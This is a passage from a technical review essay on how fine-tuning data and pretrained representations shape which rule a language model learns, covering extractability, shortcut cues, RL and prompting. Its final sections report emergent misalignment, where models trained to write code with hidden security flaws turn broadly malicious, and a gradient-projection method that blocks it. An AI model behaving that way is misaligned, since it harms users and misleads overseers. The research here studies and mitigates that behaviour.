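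Debiasing changes that evidence even though it adds no counterexamples. Suppose the weak model gave the correct label a probability of 0.95 for each of the 2,158 MNLI pairs that support the overlap shortcut and 0.2 for each of the 261 that contradict it. With γ = 2, the supporting pairs would have a total weight of about 5 and the contradicting pairs about 167, so the counterexamples' share of the total weight would rise from 11% to 97%. Real probabilities vary from pair to pair, but the share would clearly rise, and the hypothesis predicts that a model trained this way will rely less on overlap.

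The reply therefore removes the contradiction but makes the hypothesis less useful for examining fine-tuned models. If fine-tuning can make a feature more extractable while the model stops relying on it, a low MDL in a fine-tuned model is not evidence that the model uses the feature. Word overlap became more extractable after ordinary fine-tuning, when BERT relied on it, and even more extractable after debiasing, when BERT relied on it less.

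The reply also depends on a clear distinction between before and after fine-tuning, which disappears when developers train a model in several stages. Extractability scores measured after one round of fine-tuning also describe the model's starting point for the next. The debiased BERT models could therefore help test the two accounts.

Experimenters could compare two BERT models, one with ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI and one with debiased training on the same data. They would attach a new output layer to each and fine-tune both on a different task, such as recognising paraphrases, with ambiguous data in which word overlap is the surface cue. Word overlap is easier to extract from the debiased model, and the linguistic features that Mendelson and Belinkov probed are about equally extractable from both. The debiased model should therefore adopt the overlap rule at least as readily as the other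 if relative extractability determines the choice, but less readily if models learn which features to avoid. The experimenters would first have to repeat the extractability measurements with unfrozen weights.

### 278 models that differ only in their seed

The evidence so far comes from measuring representations, but Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, changed them and observed the effect on generalization. Their main experiments used small transformers and an artificial world of 5,175 cities with known coordinates. The pretraining text consisted of statements about how the cities relate to each other, such as the distance between city 6400 and city 8995. It identified cities only by number and never gave their coordinates, so a model had to learn the map from these relations.

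Yang and Park pretrained the same six-layer transformer 278 times, varying only the random seed that set its starting weights and the order of its data. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, which was to give the angle between two lines that each connect a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test questions mixed the two groups.

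This design resembles ambiguous data in that a model can fit the fine-tuning examples with either a single map of the world or two maps that aren't aligned with each other. Only the single map gives correct answers to the mixed questions.

The models finished pretraining with losses within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed questions after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Guessing would score 0.06. Only 62 of the 278 models scored above 0.205, a cut-off that Yang and Park chose to exclude guessing and similar strategies. Nearly all the models did well on new questions of the kind they had trained on, with a median accuracy of 0.89, so standard evaluations wouldn't have revealed the differences.

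The fine-tuning seed mattered much less. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the pretraining seed accounted for about 74% of the variation in the scores. Neither the starting weights nor the data order was enough to produce a good model by itself. When they combined the starting weights of ten models with the data orders of the others, a model's original score didn't predict the scores of new models that used its weights or its data order.

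### Replacing the representation

Yang and Park tested whether these differences came from the models' internal maps by supplying the correct map. Throughout pretraining and fine-tuning, they added a vector computed from a city's true coordinates to the model's internal activity whenever that city appeared. Average accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90.

As a control, Yang and Park shuffled the coordinates so that each city had a consistent but incorrect location. Models in this condition also learned the fine-tuning task well, with 0.87 accuracy on familiar kinds of question, but scored only 0.17 on the mixed ones. The benefit therefore came from the correct geometry and not simply from giving each city its own vector.

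In the next experiment, they copied the map that one model had learned into another. They continued pretraining a poor model, the recipient, on ordinary text while penalising the difference between its activity and that of a good model, the teacher:

loss = ‖*h*₅(*x*; recipient) − *h*₅(*x*; teacher)‖²

Here *h*₅(*x*) is the activity after the fifth of the six layers for text *x*. They kept this penalty during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the same recipients to imitate the teacher's *behaviour*, meaning the probabilities it assigned to each next symbol. The table gives accuracy on the mixed questions for two recipients.

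| Treatment | Recipient A | Recipient B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Copy the teacher's behaviour | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Copy the teacher's behaviour, five times the weight | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Copy the teacher's representation, then fine-tune normally | 0.20, falling to 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Copy the teacher's representation and hold it in place during fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Copying the behaviour made the recipients' predictions more like the teacher's, but it didn't help them generalize. Two models can therefore give nearly the same outputs on the pretraining text and still respond differently to fine-tuning because of how they represent the cities. This is strong evidence that the representation affects the result, since the teacher, text and number of training steps were the same in both conditions.

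The fourth row is a problem for the claim that the representation before fine-tuning decides the result. When Yang and Park copied the representation but fine-tuned without the penalty, most or all of the benefit disappeared. The row comes from single runs, so the exact scores are uncertain, but it suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can overwrite a useful representation instead of using it, at least when that representation comes from another model.

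Other results support this. The models that generalized best tended to change their weights least during fine-tuning (a correlation of −0.40). When Yang and Park limited how quickly each model's representation could change, many of the models that generalized poorly could no longer learn even the familiar kinds of question. Under ordinary fine-tuning, these models had apparently fitted the data by changing their representations. Extractability before fine-tuning may therefore matter partly because it affects how much a model has to change its representation to fit the data.

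### What a probe could predict

Replacing the representation had a large effect, but measurements of the original representations predicted the results only weakly. Before any fine-tuning, Yang and Park trained a linear probe on each pretrained model to recover the answer to the angle task. They counted a model as good if it scored at least 0.30 after fine-tuning, and 15 models did. The tenth of the models with the best probe scores included seven of these 15, well above the one or two expected by chance, but the other eight had lower probe scores.

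The probe's scores correlated with accuracy at 0.32 after ordinary fine-tuning and at 0.64 when the experimenters limited changes to the representation. Simpler measures, based on how accurately a probe could recover the cities' coordinates within each group or across the two, had almost no relation to how well the model generalized after fine-tuning (correlations of at most 0.16 in absolute value).

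If representations determine generalization, a probe for the map might be expected to predict it better than it does. Yang and Park acknowledge that their interventions don't identify which property of a representation matters. The probes may have measured the wrong thing. They measured how well a linear probe recovered the answer or the coordinates after training on a fixed amount of data, not how many examples it needed to learn them. Code lengths for the same 278 models might predict generalization better, and that many models would give a far more precise estimate of the relationship than 20 feature pairs.

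### The same intervention in Pythia

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with Pythia, a family of public language models. They used the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters because each comes in ten versions that differ only in their pretraining seed.

The fine-tuning data contained facts about 400 invented people, such as which city each person lives in and which country that city is in. For 240 of them, the data also included the country the person lives in, which follows from combining those two facts. The models were tested on the country for the other 160. A model could learn the 240 answers by memorising them or by combining the two facts, but only combining them works for the other 160.

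With ordinary fine-tuning, the smaller models scored between 0.21 and 0.32 on the test, depending on the pretraining seed, and the larger ones between 0.30 and 0.54. Guessing would score 0.05. Yang and Park then copied representations from strong models into weak ones. They also ran a control in which the penalty kept a weak model close to its own original representation, because limiting how much the representation changes might help regardless of the teacher.

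| Weak model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Held to its own representation | Teacher's representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters, layer 10 of 12 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 410 million parameters, first model, layers 20 and 22 of 24 | 0.28 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.47–0.56 |
| 410 million parameters, second model, layers 20 and 22 of 24 | 0.37 | 0.31–0.37 | 0.48–0.55 |

The ranges cover different layers, penalty strengths and, in the last column, two teachers. In 22 of the 24 combinations tested at those layers, every run with a teacher's representation beat every control run. As in the artificial world, copying the teacher's behaviour had little effect, even though the recipients' predictions matched the teacher's on 92% to 96% of next words or word pieces.

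The method worked only with some settings. At layer 2 of the smaller model and layer 16 of the larger one, the teacher added little beyond the benefit of limiting change. In an earlier trial with layers 8 and 12 of the larger model and stronger penalties, the recipients did no better than the controls. Yang and Park report each run's best score on the test questions during fine-tuning, which makes all the scores somewhat too high, but this shouldn't favour the teacher's representation over the controls because they scored both the same way.

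### How close this is to a contest between two features

These experiments show that changing a model's representation can change how it generalizes from the same fine-tuning data. Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis is more specific, because it concerns the *relative* extractability of two features that both predict the label.

Yang and Park's tasks don't include a surface cue of this kind. In MSGS, a model that follows title case gives a definite wrong answer to every disambiguating test sentence, so its errors show which rule it is using. A model with a poor map of the cities mostly just gets the mixed questions wrong. It lacks something it needs to answer correctly, whereas BERT on HANS could learn the right distinction but relied on word overlap. The Pythia task is closer, since memorising and combining facts both fit the training data. But memorising isn't a property of the input that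 a probe could measure, so MDL(*s*) has no clear meaning for that task.

The interventions also change too much at once to isolate extractability. Copying a teacher's representation transfers whatever the teacher's vectors contain at that layer, which could include a learned preference as well as more accessible features. The same problem would arise if experimenters copied RoBERTa-base's representation into a model pretrained on a billion words and then fine-tuned that model on MSGS. This experiment is feasible because the two models have the same design and size. Success would show that the linguistic preference can be transferred, but not whether it comes from extractability.

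A better test would change how easily a model can extract one feature but not the other. *Concept ablation fine-tuning* is a step toward such a test. Researchers find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to an unwanted concept, then remove each activation vector's component along that direction during fine-tuning. According to Yang and Park, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) show that this can steer how the fine-tuned model generalizes.

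If the correct choice in a question-answering dataset is always the longest one, a model can learn to choose either correct answers or long ones. Removing from the model's representations a direction that encodes answer length would make length hard to extract while leaving the questions and labels unchanged. If the model then learned to choose correct answers instead of long ones, the extractability of length must have affected which rule it learned.

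However, complete removal is an extreme case. Everyone can agree that a model won't use a cue it cannot detect, including someone who thinks that extractability makes no difference once both features are detectable. To test the graded relation that Lovering and colleagues propose, experimenters could remove only part of the cue:

*h*′ = *h* − α(*h* · *v*)*v*

In this formula, *h* is the model's original vector, *v* is the cue's direction (length 1), and α runs from 0 for no change to 1 for complete removal. At each value of α, researchers would measure MDL(*s*) and MDL(*t*) and then fine-tune the model on the ambiguous data. If relative extractability causes the choice, the model should need fewer counterexamples as α rises and the cue becomes harder to extract, even when a probe can still detect the cue perfectly. Researchers could also use the code lengths to check whether the intervention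 worked as intended, since fine-tuning might recover the cue from other directions, or removing the cue might damage the target feature.

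## Reinforcement learning, prompting and newer models

Lovering and colleagues found a relation between extractability and the adopted rule in models from 2018 to 2020, fine-tuned to label sentences. Developers now also train models by rewarding them for the text they generate, and users can teach a model a task without training it by putting a few examples in its prompt. Current models are also far larger than BERT. There is less evidence about these cases, and much of it doesn't involve two competing features.

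### Rewards instead of labels

In reinforcement learning, a model writes a response, the response receives a score, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, adapted Lovering and colleagues' experiment to this kind of training. They gave GPT-2 the start of a film review, usually with a short prefix added, and had it write the next few dozen words. The target feature was a property of the prompt that determined whether the continuation should be positive or negative.

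For a prompt *x* and a continuation *y*, the reward was

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *M*(*x* + *y*) if *t*(*x*) = 1, and −*M*(*x* + *y*) if *t*(*x*) = 0

Here *M* is a second language model's score for how positive the whole text is. The experimenters rescaled the reward to lie between 0 and 1.

In one task, the prefix gives a rating out of ten. The target feature is a high rating and the surface cue is the word "review".

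| Kind | Example of a prefix | Text that earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 8/10 review: | positive |
| Neither | 3/10: | negative |
| Cue only | 3/10 review: | negative |
| Target only | 8/10: | positive |

Training used the first two kinds of prompts, plus a varying share of cue-only counterexamples. Target-only prompts appeared only in the test. The last column below gives the counterexample rate at which GPT-2 began to earn a high reward on cue-only prompts.

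| Target feature | Surface cue | Relative extractability | Rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Starts with a dash | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating | Contains "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" rather than "movie" | Starts with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Contains "$" (after any "#") | Contains "#" | 1.33 | 0% |
| Contains "$" (before any "#") | Contains "#" | 1.58 | 0% |
| Starts with a dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | 0% |

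When the training data contained no counterexamples, the average reward on the cue-only and target-only prompts rose with relative extractability. Cruz and colleagues call the correlations in their experiments statistically significant, but they don't give a coefficient in the text, and this set has only six tasks. They found similar patterns with a larger version of GPT-2 and with four tasks about toxic text, although they used the smaller model's code lengths for both model sizes.

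The order of the tasks fits the hypothesis, but the individual rates are less certain. The ratios for the "film" and rating tasks are 0.65 and 0.57, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, so noise could easily explain their order.

The 50% rate for counting spaces probably doesn't show that the model adopted the target feature. At that rate, half of the training prompts are cue-only and a quarter have neither feature, so negative text is correct for 75% of them. The reward on "both" prompts dropped sharply in this task when counterexamples were common, and the researchers suggest that the model had learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. Such a model earns a high reward on every cue-only prompt without using either feature.

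Their rule for excluding runs would not have detected this. They discarded runs in which the model earned a low reward on "neither" prompts, because training had evidently failed to produce a good model, so their results describe only the remaining runs. They compare this exclusion to the usual practice of keeping only fine-tuned models that improve on the original. But "neither" prompts call for negative text, so the rule removes a model that always writes positive text and keeps one that always writes negative text.

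The results on target-only prompts were mixed. GPT-2 earned a high reward on them without any counterexamples when the target was the initial dash, the easiest target to extract. In the rating task, the reward rose as the experimenters added cue-only counterexamples, but in most of the other tasks, adding them did not reliably teach the model to handle target-only prompts. All the counterexamples were one-sided, so the model could have followed the conjunction rule, which requires both features.

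This experiment is more convincing than the supervised one in one respect. Measuring MDL(*t*) involves classifying prompts, but the outcome depends on the text GPT-2 writes, so the correlation is less likely to come from measuring the same thing twice.

Reinforcement learning may also need more counterexamples than supervised fine-tuning, because a model can't be rewarded for a correct response until it writes one. If a model gives the right response to a counterexample only 1% of the time, supervised fine-tuning still shows it the correct answer and pushes it towards that answer with a strength of 0.99. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the right response and 0 for the wrong one, the average push is only 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. The algorithm that Cruz and colleagues used is more complicated, but it too learns only from text that the model has written.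 Their thresholds can't confirm this prediction, because their tasks differ from Lovering and colleagues' tasks.

### Choosing a rule from a prompt

A large language model can often learn a task from labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested which rule two versions of GPT-3 follow when the examples fit more than one rule.

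Each prompt contained 16 examples, eight for each label. In one set, the reviews labelled 1 were positive and about films, while those labelled 0 were negative and about restaurants. In the test reviews, the two features predicted different labels, as in a positive review of a restaurant. The experimenters counted how often the model's answers matched each feature, so 50% would mean no preference.

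Both versions strongly preferred sentiment to nearly every alternative, including length, final punctuation and the presence of a word such as "food". On natural language inference, the original version tended to follow shallow features such as word overlap, while the version with instruction tuning (further training to follow requests) followed entailment. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed the second version to similar tasks. The two versions also had different pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

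They then tried to steer the models towards the feature that competed with the task's usual label. Before this steering, the instruction-tuned version's agreement with that feature was 30.5%, averaged over the tasks.

| Change to the prompt | Agreement with the competing feature |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Include examples that separate the two features | 51.6% |
| State the intended rule | 54.7% |
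| Use meaningful labels, such as "short" and "long" | 54.9% |
| Explain each example's label | 64.3% |

Changing the labels from "0" and "1" to "short" and "long" without changing the examples worked about as well as adding examples that separate the features. Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis doesn't account for this effect, since their classifiers learned labels with no meaning of their own. A prompt can indicate which task the user has in mind, but strong preferences were hard to overcome. The instruction-tuned version kept classifying by sentiment even when prompted to use punctuation.

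MDL measures how many examples a network needs to learn a feature by changing its weights, so it does not apply directly to prompting. A feature that a model learns quickly during fine-tuning might take many examples to convey in a prompt, or the reverse.

An experimenter could compute a similar code length from prompts alone, by prompting the model for the first label with no examples, the second with one example, and so on, then adding up −log₂ *p* for the correct labels. With 16 examples, the uniform code takes only 16 bits, so one prompt could barely distinguish an easy feature from a moderately hard one. Averaging over many prompts would help, but the total would still depend on the label words and the order of the examples. A short code might also mean only that the task was familiar from training, as sentiment analysis would be.

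### Relabelled facts in eleven newer models

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) provides the best evidence that a measurement of a recent model can predict how it will generalize after fine-tuning. Mehri and Schütze asked why a model can build on some of the facts it knows but not on others, and tested eleven models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters.

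A model that knows which continent each place is in can complete "Paris is located in" with "Europe". Mehri and Schütze replaced each continent with a random animal, so that Europe became a crab and Asia a zebra. They fine-tuned the model on sentences about an imaginary novel in which each place has an animal as its emblem. The model learned that the emblem of Paris is a crab, but not that the animals stand for continents. They then tested whether the model would also give a crab to Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data. Memorising the emblem of Paris isn't enough to do this, because the model has to use something that the two cities have in common.

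They did this for 70 relations, including the city where a company has its headquarters and the official language of a town's country. Every model learned the fine-tuning facts perfectly but generalized much better for some relations than for others.

To predict the difference, the researchers measured how *linearly readable* each relation was before fine-tuning. They took the model's activity at the end of "Paris", compressed it to 16 numbers, and trained a linear probe to recover "Europe". The probe's score was its accuracy on places left out of its training, minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. They also measured *recall*, how often the model itself picked the right continent from the possible answers. The table gives the range of correlations across the eleven models.

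| Predictor | Held constant | Correlation with generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | Nothing | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability | Recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability | All four controls | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | Nothing | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall | Linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The four controls are recall, the number of possible answers, the number of fine-tuning subjects (places, companies and so on), and how often the subjects occur in a large pretraining collection. For instance, a relation with few possible answers might be easier for both the probe and the fine-tuned model, which would produce a correlation even if readability had no effect. The controls reduce the correlation but leave most of it. The correlation also barely changed when the researchers redrew the random labels or replaced the animals with other kinds of word.

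The probe also helps to explain individual errors by the fine-tuned models, though most errors have some other source. If a model gives Munich a zebra, one can translate the error back to "Asia" and check whether the probe also ranked Asia highly for Munich. Mehri and Schütze divided the credit for each error among several possible explanations. The probe's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled each model's wrong answers among the subjects. The pretrained model's own three highest-ranked answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

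These results also show that a probe on frozen representations predicted the outcome of fine-tuning very well, which Lovering and colleagues could not show with their unfrozen classifiers. The probe is scored by accuracy rather than code length, but it learns from few examples (as few as 25 subjects), so it can score high only if it can learn the relation quickly.

The measurement and the outcome are again closely related. Whether a group of places is labeled "Europe" or "crab" makes no difference to a probe, so both procedures test whether a learner can sort places into the same groups from limited examples. The correlation is still informative because fine-tuning changed all the model's weights and could have used knowledge that a linear probe of one vector can't extract.

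More importantly, this experiment has no surface cue that the model could use instead of the structure. It shows that a model generalizes better when the structure it needs is easy to extract, but not that it picks the more extractable of two features that both fit the data. Mehri and Schütze's data would allow such a test, because six of their relations describe the same 300 towns. A model could be trained on examples in which small northern towns have crabs and large southern towns have zebras. Its answers for large northern towns would then show whether it had followed size or latitude.

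### Word overlap in newer models

Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, used data with familiar shortcuts. They fine-tuned models from the OPT, OLMo2 and SmolLM families on up to 128 natural language inference examples and tested them on several other datasets, including the word-overlap challenge sets HANS and PAWS.

With 128 examples from MNLI, the largest OLMo2 model (32 billion parameters) scored 87.4% on MNLI but only 61.5% on HANS. SmolLM, with 3 billion parameters, scored 93.7% and 63.4%. Guessing would score 50% on either test. Newer models can still do poorly when word overlap is misleading, at least when they learn from so few examples. BERT learned from nearly 400,000 examples, so comparing its scores with these doesn't show how far models have improved.

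A model's scores on HANS and PAWS do not always rise and fall together during fine-tuning, as they should if giving up the overlap shortcut were a single change in the model. After accounting for accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs, the correlation between the two scores was 0.84 for SmolLM but −0.49 for the largest OLMo2 model. Boglioni and colleagues found no overall pattern across models and tests. A model's success on one challenge set is therefore weak evidence about how it will perform on another, even when both seem to involve the same cue.

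### Forecasting the effects of fine-tuning

To use relative extractability, an experimenter has to name the two competing features in advance. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a broader forecast of how much fine-tuning on one subject will change a model's accuracy on others. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that translates a model's activity into thousands of dimensions, only a few of which are active at once. A dimension often corresponds to a recognisable concept.

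The researchers first put worked solutions from the fine-tuning data into the model's prompt and find the 100 dimensions whose activity changes most. They then measure how strongly those dimensions respond to questions on another subject. A strong response gives a high *transferability score*, which predicts a large change in accuracy on that subject after fine-tuning.

The first step assumes that reading the examples affects a model much as training on them does. This was partly true. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 817 mathematics problems, 57 of the 100 dimensions they had predicted were among the 100 that changed most.

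Across three models, the score's correlation with the size of the change was above 0.6, and above 0.75 for a version that also uses in-context examples in the second step. The correlations would probably be lower for subjects in general, because the researchers tested the score on subjects with especially large or small changes, and choosing extreme cases tends to increase a correlation.

When they tried to predict the changes directly from the model's activations, with or without the autoencoder, they found no meaningful correlation. Mehri and Schütze had more success with raw activations, but they knew which relation fine-tuning would build on and trained a probe for it. This suggests that activations are most useful as a predictor once a researcher knows which features the training will affect.

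Reinforcement learning makes those features harder to identify. The score correlated only weakly with the effects of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and the predicted dimensions overlapped much less with the ones that changed. The correlation became strong again when the researchers used the dimensions that had actually changed, so the forecast had failed mainly at identifying them. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses, which are not available in advance to put in a prompt.

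A transferability score predicts how much accuracy will change. Two models could follow different rules and lose the same number of points, so even an accurate score would not identify the rule a model adopts.

### A narrow rule and a broad one

Fine-tuning data can also leave open how widely a behaviour should apply. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write code with hidden security flaws and found that it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This is called *emergent misalignment*.

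The training data fit both a narrow rule, to write insecure code when asked for code, and a broad one, to behave like a malicious assistant everywhere. All the training requests are about code, so both rules produce the same answers to them. Questions on other topics can distinguish the two. The rules differ in scope, because the narrow one applies only to requests for code, whereas the rules in earlier experiments depended on two competing properties of the input, the surface cue and the target feature.

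There is some evidence that the broad rule is easier for models to learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite a study by Soligo and colleagues (2026) in which the general solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No run fitted the training data equally well and behaved clearly better on other questions. The different schedules may all have led to the same solution, so this result doesn't show that narrower solutions are rare.

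The pretrained model also had some influence on which questions drew bad answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues recorded the model's activations for each test question before the narrow fine-tuning. These activations predicted 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how harmless the answers were afterwards. The rest must depend partly on the training data, because otherwise every narrow dataset would lead to bad answers on the same questions. The activations predict where misalignment appears once a model has it, but not which rule a model will adopt.

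MDL would be a natural way to compare the two rules, but none of the studies of emergent misalignment described here reports it, so the claim that the broad rule is easier rests on other measures. Using MDL would also take some adaptation, since a researcher would need to measure it both for learning a behaviour in one setting and for learning it in all settings. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike (2026)* says that researchers still disagree about why narrow data generalise so broadly.

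### Blocking the broad rule

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, treat emergent misalignment as a kind of shortcut learning. In their account, whoever builds the dataset ties the task to a *persona*, the kind of character who would write such text. Betley and colleagues generated their insecure code with a model instructed to hide flaws as a malicious programmer would. A model fine-tuned on the same code in an educational setting did not become broadly misaligned, so the difference must come from how the code was presented.

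Gilligan-Lee and colleagues explain the persona's influence by how gradients add up across examples. A gradient is the change to the weights that would reduce the loss on an example. They split each example's gradient into a persona part and a task part. The persona is the same in every example, so its gradients all point in one direction and accumulate. Insecure code includes many unrelated kinds of flaw, so the task gradients spread over many directions. If the two parts have equal total strength but the task part spreads evenly over 25 directions, its strength in each direction is only 1/√25, or a fifth, of the persona's.

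They also assume that the persona part is much larger overall, because pretraining gives a model no basis for predicting that every piece of code has a malicious author. This assumption is plausible, but the method's mathematical guarantees depend on it.

If the account is right, the strongest direction in the weight changes after fine-tuning should be the persona. The method uses this in three steps:

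1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. In each part of the network that was trained, find the strongest direction in the weight change, which the singular value decomposition gives as a pair of vectors *u* and *v*.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again, removing that direction from every gradient *g*:

*g*′ = *g* − ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩*uv*ᵀ

Here ⟨*g*, *uv*ᵀ⟩ is the size of the gradient's component in that direction. Unlike concept ablation, this method doesn't alter the pretrained representation and only prevents fine-tuning from making the model rely on it more. Nobody has to name or label the unwanted concept beforehand.

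The researchers tested the method on insecure code with a 32-billion-parameter model. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to test it on subtly bad medical advice and on a politically skewed set of Reddit posts about finance.

| Training data | Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | With gradient projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers elsewhere | 59.1% | 0% |
| Insecure code | The same, coherent answers only | 4.0% | 0% |
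| Insecure code | Insecure code when asked for code | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Medical advice | Misaligned answers elsewhere, coherent only | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| Medical advice | Match to the training style (0 to 5) | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Reddit posts | Probability of a right-leaning answer elsewhere | 0.473 | 0.397 |
| Reddit posts | Substance of financial advice (0 to 5) | 0.77 | 0.99 |

Before fine-tuning on the Reddit posts, the probability of a right-leaning answer was 0.336, so the method removed more than half of the drift.

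The insecure-code results show that the model could learn the narrow rule, because it still wrote insecure code for 92.3% of the coding requests while behaving well elsewhere. As with BERT and word overlap, ordinary fine-tuning had led it to the broad rule for some reason other than an inability to learn the narrow one. This is consistent with the broad rule being easier to learn, but the experiment didn't measure how easy either rule was.

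The choice of direction also mattered. In another version, the researchers found the direction by comparing the model's activity during answers labelled as aligned and misaligned. Misalignment among coherent answers fell to 0.6% after one pass through the data but rose to 3.3% after two, which they attribute to the model using other directions for the persona. With the unlabelled method, misalignment had not returned after three passes.

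Emergent misalignment is also hard to measure reliably. The gap between 59.1% and 4.0% in the table comes entirely from whether incoherent answers count. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which changing the judge or cut-off substantially changed the measured rate for the same answers.

Surface cues can also distort the results of these experiments. In *An Emergent Mirage (2026)*, a few well-behaved examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but this was largely an artifact of response length in the training data. After the experimenters evened out the lengths while preserving the content, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.
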